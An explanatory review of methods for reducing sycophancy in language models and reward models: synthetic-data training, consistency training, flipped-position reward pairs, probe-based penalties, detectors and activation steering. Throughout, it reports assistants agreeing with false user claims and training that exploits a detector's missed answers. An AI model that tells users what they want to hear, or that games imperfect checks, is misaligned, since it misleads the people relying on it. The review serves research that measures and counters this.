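In 2023, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned assistants on synthetic data. They took labelled examples from 17 public datasets for language tasks, including sentiment analysis, paraphrase detection and irony detection, and turned them into true or false claims, for example that "this movie is great" is positive sentiment. In each prompt, an invented linguistics professor agreed or disagreed with a claim at random, and the assistant had to say whether it agreed with the claim. The professor's opinion was random so that it would not help predict the correct response, which depended only on whether the claim was true.

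"Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models" describes a filter applied before training each model, which removed the claims the model had judged wrongly when no user opinion was present. The paper argues that a model can't learn that a claim's truth is independent of the user's opinion if it doesn't know whether the claim is true, and might learn to answer at random instead. The remaining examples were mixed with ordinary instruction data, and each model was trained for 1,000 steps, which took about 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model.

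The training reduced agreement with users' opinions on politics, philosophy and language research by 4.7% to 10.0%, depending on the model, although every question in the synthetic data had a correct answer. It also almost eliminated agreement with incorrect sums in the larger models, although the data contained no mathematics. Scores on two general benchmarks barely changed.

The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, began to agree with every false sum, even when the user gave no opinion. Wei and colleagues suggest that it was too small to judge the original claims and guessed many of them correctly, so filtering out the ones it got wrong still left some it did not understand. A 62-billion-parameter model was almost perfect on the sums with full filtering but behaved erratically without it. On the opinion questions, agreement slowly rose again after about 1,000 training steps.

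Researchers disagree about how far the improvement spread across subjects. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, write that sycophancy fell by an average of 20% on the questions about language research but that the method failed to generalize to politics and philosophy. Wei and colleagues describe the reductions on those two subjects as smaller but not negligible. The two accounts are compatible if both papers mean percentage points and the overall reductions are simple averages over the three subjects. Agreement on politics and philosophy would then have fallen by only about 1 or 2 points each.

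The format of the prompts may explain this pattern. In the training prompts, a user introduces himself, endorses a claim and asks for an opinion on it. The questions about language research and the false sums resembled these prompts, but the political and philosophical questions used a different format, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. Although the training data drew on 17 datasets, every example followed the same template, so the assistants may have learned to disregard users' opinions mainly when they were expressed in that format.

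The test also used only false sums, so an assistant that had learned to contradict the user would have scored perfectly. Wei and colleagues did not test true sums because the models, especially the small ones, often failed to recognize them as true even when the user gave no opinion.

### Flipping the user's position

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a later method for assistants that does not require the developer to know the correct answer. The assistant first answers a question with no user opinion in the prompt. The researchers then add a user's preference for a wrong option to the prompt and train the assistant to give its original answer. They train on questions from ARC, OpenbookQA and BigBench-Hard and test on MMLU, which has new questions on many subjects.

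In principle, this could work for contested topics too, because the target is the assistant's own answer, which need not be objectively correct. But the users in the training prompts always prefer a wrong option, so an assistant could also learn to avoid whatever the user suggests. The researchers' test of general ability would not reveal this habit, because it uses MMLU questions without suggestions. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by using training prompts in which users agree with true claims as often as false ones.

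For a reward model, the equivalent is to place the same pair of answers under prompts from users on opposite sides. Suppose that the for-answer is better. The developer labels it as preferred under both the for-user and the against-user. In the notation of the crossed test, it leads by 2(b + a) under the for-user and by 2(b − a) under the against-user, so the combined loss is

−log σ(2b + 2a) − log σ(2b − 2a)

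For any fixed b, this loss is lowest when a = 0. For example, when b = 0.5, the loss is about 0.63 at a = 0 and 0.70 at a = 0.3. Training on these pairs therefore discourages the agreement preference but still lets the reward model favour the better answer. The developer has to copy the original label to the flipped prompt, because a rater who saw that prompt might switch to the answer that agrees with the new user.

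Pairs like these should work better if they cover more topics. Agreement would then not predict the label on any of those topics, so learning a separate agreement bonus for one of them would raise the reward model's loss. Varying how users express their opinions should also help, given the results with the fixed template.

Copied labels suit factual questions, where one answer is correct. On the minimum wage, labels that always prefer the same side would remove the preference for agreement but teach the reward model to favour that side. A developer could instead write two equally good answers and label them as tied for both users, which makes the loss lowest when a and b are both zero.

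*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses ties in a similar way for features other than agreement. It pairs a question with two answers that don't address it and labels the answers as tied. This trains the reward model to give no extra score for a feature such as bullet points when the content is irrelevant. Applying the method to user positions would require equally good answers, because otherwise the ties would also train the model to ignore quality.

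*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) trains the reward to be statistically independent of an unwanted factor such as length. According to the paper, this is necessary but not sufficient to ensure that changing the factor would leave the reward unchanged. Ideally, training would use pairs that differ only in that factor, but it is very hard to turn a 100-word answer into an otherwise identical 50-word one. Flipping a user's stated position is much easier, since it may require changing only one sentence in the prompt.

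These two properties can differ when a reward model's preference for agreement depends on the topic. Suppose a reward model has a = 0.3 on nuclear energy and a = −0.3 on the minimum wage, with no side preference on either topic and the same average score on both. When the two topics are pooled, half of the agreeing answers score 0.3 above that average and half score 0.3 below it, and the same is true of the disagreeing answers. The pooled scores are therefore independent of agreement, although the user's position affects the scores on both topics.

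*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) divides a reward model's internal representation into a part that should determine the score and a part that should not. The paper reports that this makes the scores substantially less sensitive to sycophantic bias and answer length than those of strong alternatives. However, lower overall sensitivity would not show whether the model still prefers agreement on a few topics.

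### Subtracting a penalty from the score

A developer can also keep the original reward model and subtract a penalty for agreement. Papadatos and Freedman did this with a probe inside the reward model that gives each answer a sycophancy score S, positive for sycophantic answers and negative for others. The corrected reward is

r_new = r − λ·S

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They chose λ so that the penalty varied three-quarters as much as the original reward across answers to the same prompt.

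A probe trained only on opinion questions about language research gave a positive sycophancy score to any agreement. Penalizing responses by this score would also discourage agreeing that the Earth is round. The full training set therefore included questions about the sentiment of movie reviews, on which agreement counted as sycophantic only if the user was wrong. It also included open-ended questions and comments on poems. It had fewer than 400 examples, and the probe trained on it classified 94% of test examples correctly.

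In a test of the penalty, the assistant OpenChat-3.5 commented on 300 poems that a user claimed to like or dislike. Comments were selected by best-of-N, with N up to 32, using either the original scores of the reward model UltraRM or the corrected ones. The effect of the user's opinion was measured as how often feedback was more positive after a stated like than with no stated opinion, minus how often it was more positive after a stated dislike. As N grew, this difference increased with the original scores and decreased with the corrected ones.

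With a second reward model, Starling-RM, sycophancy already fell as N grew under the original scores, and it fell faster with the penalty. Papadatos and Freedman suggest that Starling-RM may have avoided human bias because it learned only from synthetic preferences, or that it was too small to learn to favour sycophancy. The language model that generated those preferences was itself sycophantic, which weakens the first explanation.

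These results do not show that the penalty works on new subjects, because the probe was trained on comments about other poems. Political questions left out of the probe's training provide better evidence. Sycophantic answers to them scored 2.9 higher on average than non-sycophantic ones, nearly as large as the 3.2 difference for new poems, so the probe seems to have learned something that applies beyond its training subjects. But the average could hide failures on particular political issues, and the researchers did not test whether the corrected reward would select less sycophantic political answers.

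### How large the penalty should be

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that prevents training from making an assistant more sycophantic. They consider every possible trained assistant that agrees with a false belief no more often than it did before training. Among these, they choose the one closest to the result of ordinary training, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Their Theorem 6 shows that there is exactly one such assistant and that developers can in principle obtain it by training on

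r_new = r − λ·A

when the user's position is false, and on the original reward otherwise. Here A is again 1 for agreement and 0 for correction. The required penalty for each prompt is

λ = max(0, (1/β) · ln(m₁ / m₀))

where m₁ is the average of e^(β·r) over the assistant's original agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average over its corrections.

The penalty λ needed to keep agreement at its original rate follows from the ideal training formula. Ordinary training multiplies the total probability of agreeing answers by m₁ and that of corrections by m₀, then rescales the two to add up to 1. The penalty multiplies m₁ by e^(−βλ). Agreement stays at its original rate when m₁·e^(−βλ) = m₀, so λ = ln(m₁/m₀)/β. If m₁ is smaller than m₀, no penalty is needed.

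In the first goldfish example, every agreeing answer scored 0.41 higher than a correction. With β = 1, m₁ is 1.5 and m₀ is 1, so the penalty λ is ln(1.5), or about 0.41, which cancels the bonus. In the second example, rare flattery pulled the average score of agreement 0.09 below that of correction, but m₁ is still 1.35, so the required penalty is 0.30. A developer who looked only at the average gap would wrongly conclude that no penalty was necessary. The penalty also depends on the strength of training. In the second example, it rises to 0.38 when β is 5.

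Calculating a separate penalty λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation and might not work on new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also propose a single λ for all false beliefs. This guarantees only that agreement does not rise on average. If the reward model's bonus for agreement differs between topics, a single penalty won't remove the difference. Suppose that agreeing with a false claim adds 0.8 to the score if the claim is about nuclear energy and nothing if it is about the minimum wage, and that the assistant originally agrees half the time on both. With β = 1 and equal numbers of prompts, the single penalty is 0.4, and agreement rises to 60% on nuclear energy and falls to 40% on the minimum wage.

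Even the separate penalties would only keep agreement at its level before preference training. In the opinion test by Yang and colleagues, SmolLM3 already agreed with most users at that stage, and a similar correction for opinions would not reduce that agreement. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend starting earlier, when selecting data for pretraining and instruction tuning.

Theorem 6 also does not cover most political disputes, because it applies the penalty only to false beliefs. A developer could extend it by penalising agreement with users on both sides. In the notation of the crossed test, agreement would then add 2a − λ to the score, so a penalty of λ = 0.6 would cancel a preference of a = 0.3. This penalty would not change any side preference, and a larger one would reward contradicting the user. Shapira and colleagues did not test their correction in practice.

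### When the detector fails on one topic

The penalty works only if something can detect agreement reliably during training. Shapira and colleagues suggest using a language-model judge, a small classifier or a probe. They warn that all of these will make mistakes, because answers often imply a stance or convey it through emphasis. Training may then favour answers that exploit those mistakes.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter on a single topic. Suppose that agreement adds 0.41 to the score on every topic, that the assistant originally agrees half the time, and that β is 5. Without a penalty, agreement rises to 88%. Now suppose that a penalty of 2 applies to every agreeing answer the detector catches, and that the detector never flags a disagreeing answer. On a topic where the detector misses 2% of agreeing answers, agreement falls to 13%. On a topic where it misses 20%,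 agreement still rises from 50% to 60%, and nearly all of the agreeing answers are ones the detector misses. Increasing the penalty would barely change this, because the missed answers never receive it.

The original reward model in this example preferred agreement equally on every topic, and the detector's uneven errors made the corrected reward topic-dependent. A detector that confuses the two sides could even strengthen the preference for agreement. When BERT-base took a side on arguments supporting abortion, it chose the right one only 43% of the time. A detector with that accuracy on both agreeing and disagreeing answers would turn a penalty of λ for agreement into an average bonus of 0.14λ.

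In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on new topics. They asked 17 language models to judge everyday choices as good or bad, using 600 topics from health to personal finance. They kept a topic for a model only if the model gave the same verdict at least 80% of the time. In a new conversation, the user stated the opposite preference without an argument, and an answer counted as sycophantic if the verdict changed.

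None of the test topics appeared in the detectors' training data. The best detector, a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, had an average AUC of 0.70 (guessing gives 0.5). Two small language models used as judges without further training scored 0.59 and 0.54. An agreement detector would probably do better, because it could compare the answer with a position stated in the user's message. These detectors saw only the answer and had to infer from it that a verdict was insincere. Jiang and colleagues do not report scores on familiar topics, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty came from the topics being new.

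The detectors also did worse on answers from unfamiliar language models. A smaller RoBERTa trained on one family of models averaged 0.67 on that family and 0.60 on others. Similarly, a detector that works on an assistant's early answers may fail on later ones, because the answers change as the assistant is trained. Training the detector on several families appeared to help considerably, with an AUC of up to 0.87 on a family of open models left out of the training data.

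In the same study, the language models changed their verdict to suit the user in 39% of answers about education but 7% of those about the environment. A detector with the same error rate on both topics would miss far more sycophantic answers about education. Developers therefore need to check detectors on each topic, especially those where models most often change their verdict to suit the user.

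### The cost for users who are right

On factual questions, the detector must also determine whether the user is right. If it cannot, the penalty applies to every answer that agrees with the user. For example, a reward model might have an agreement preference of a = 0.3 and a preference for the correct answer of b = 0.5. Before any penalty, the correct answer scores 1.6 higher than the incorrect one when the user is right and 0.4 higher when the user is wrong. The table shows the effect of penalising all agreement.

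| Penalty for agreement | Correct answer's lead, user right | Correct answer's lead, user wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.6 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 2.0 | −0.4 | 2.4 |

A penalty of 0.6 removes the influence of the user's position, so the correct answer leads by the same margin whatever the user believes. When the user is right, a penalty of 1.6 makes the reward model give right and wrong answers the same score, and a penalty of 2 makes it score contradicting the user above agreeing. A test that included only mistaken users would show steady improvement as the penalty increased.

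Buchan found a similar drawback when trying to reduce agreement in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. He calculated the average difference between the model's internal activations before disagreeing and before agreeing, then added this difference to the activations while the model generated its answers. On matters of taste, such as whether cats are better than dogs, agreement fell by 92% with one side and 75% with the other. But agreement with correct factual statements, such as that the Earth is round or that vaccines do not cause autism, also fell, by 20%.

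Sycophantic agreement and other agreement lay in largely separate regions of the model's activations, but the direction that Buchan added overlapped with both about equally, so it could not target only sycophantic agreement. This is indirect evidence about penalties because Buchan changed an assistant's activations, not a reward. Still, a probe fitted only to separate agreement from disagreement could have the same problem, as the results of removing such a direction from reward models suggest. Papadatos and Freedman tried to avoid this problem by including examples in which agreeing with a correct user was not sycophantic, but they left the trade-off between control and performance for future research.
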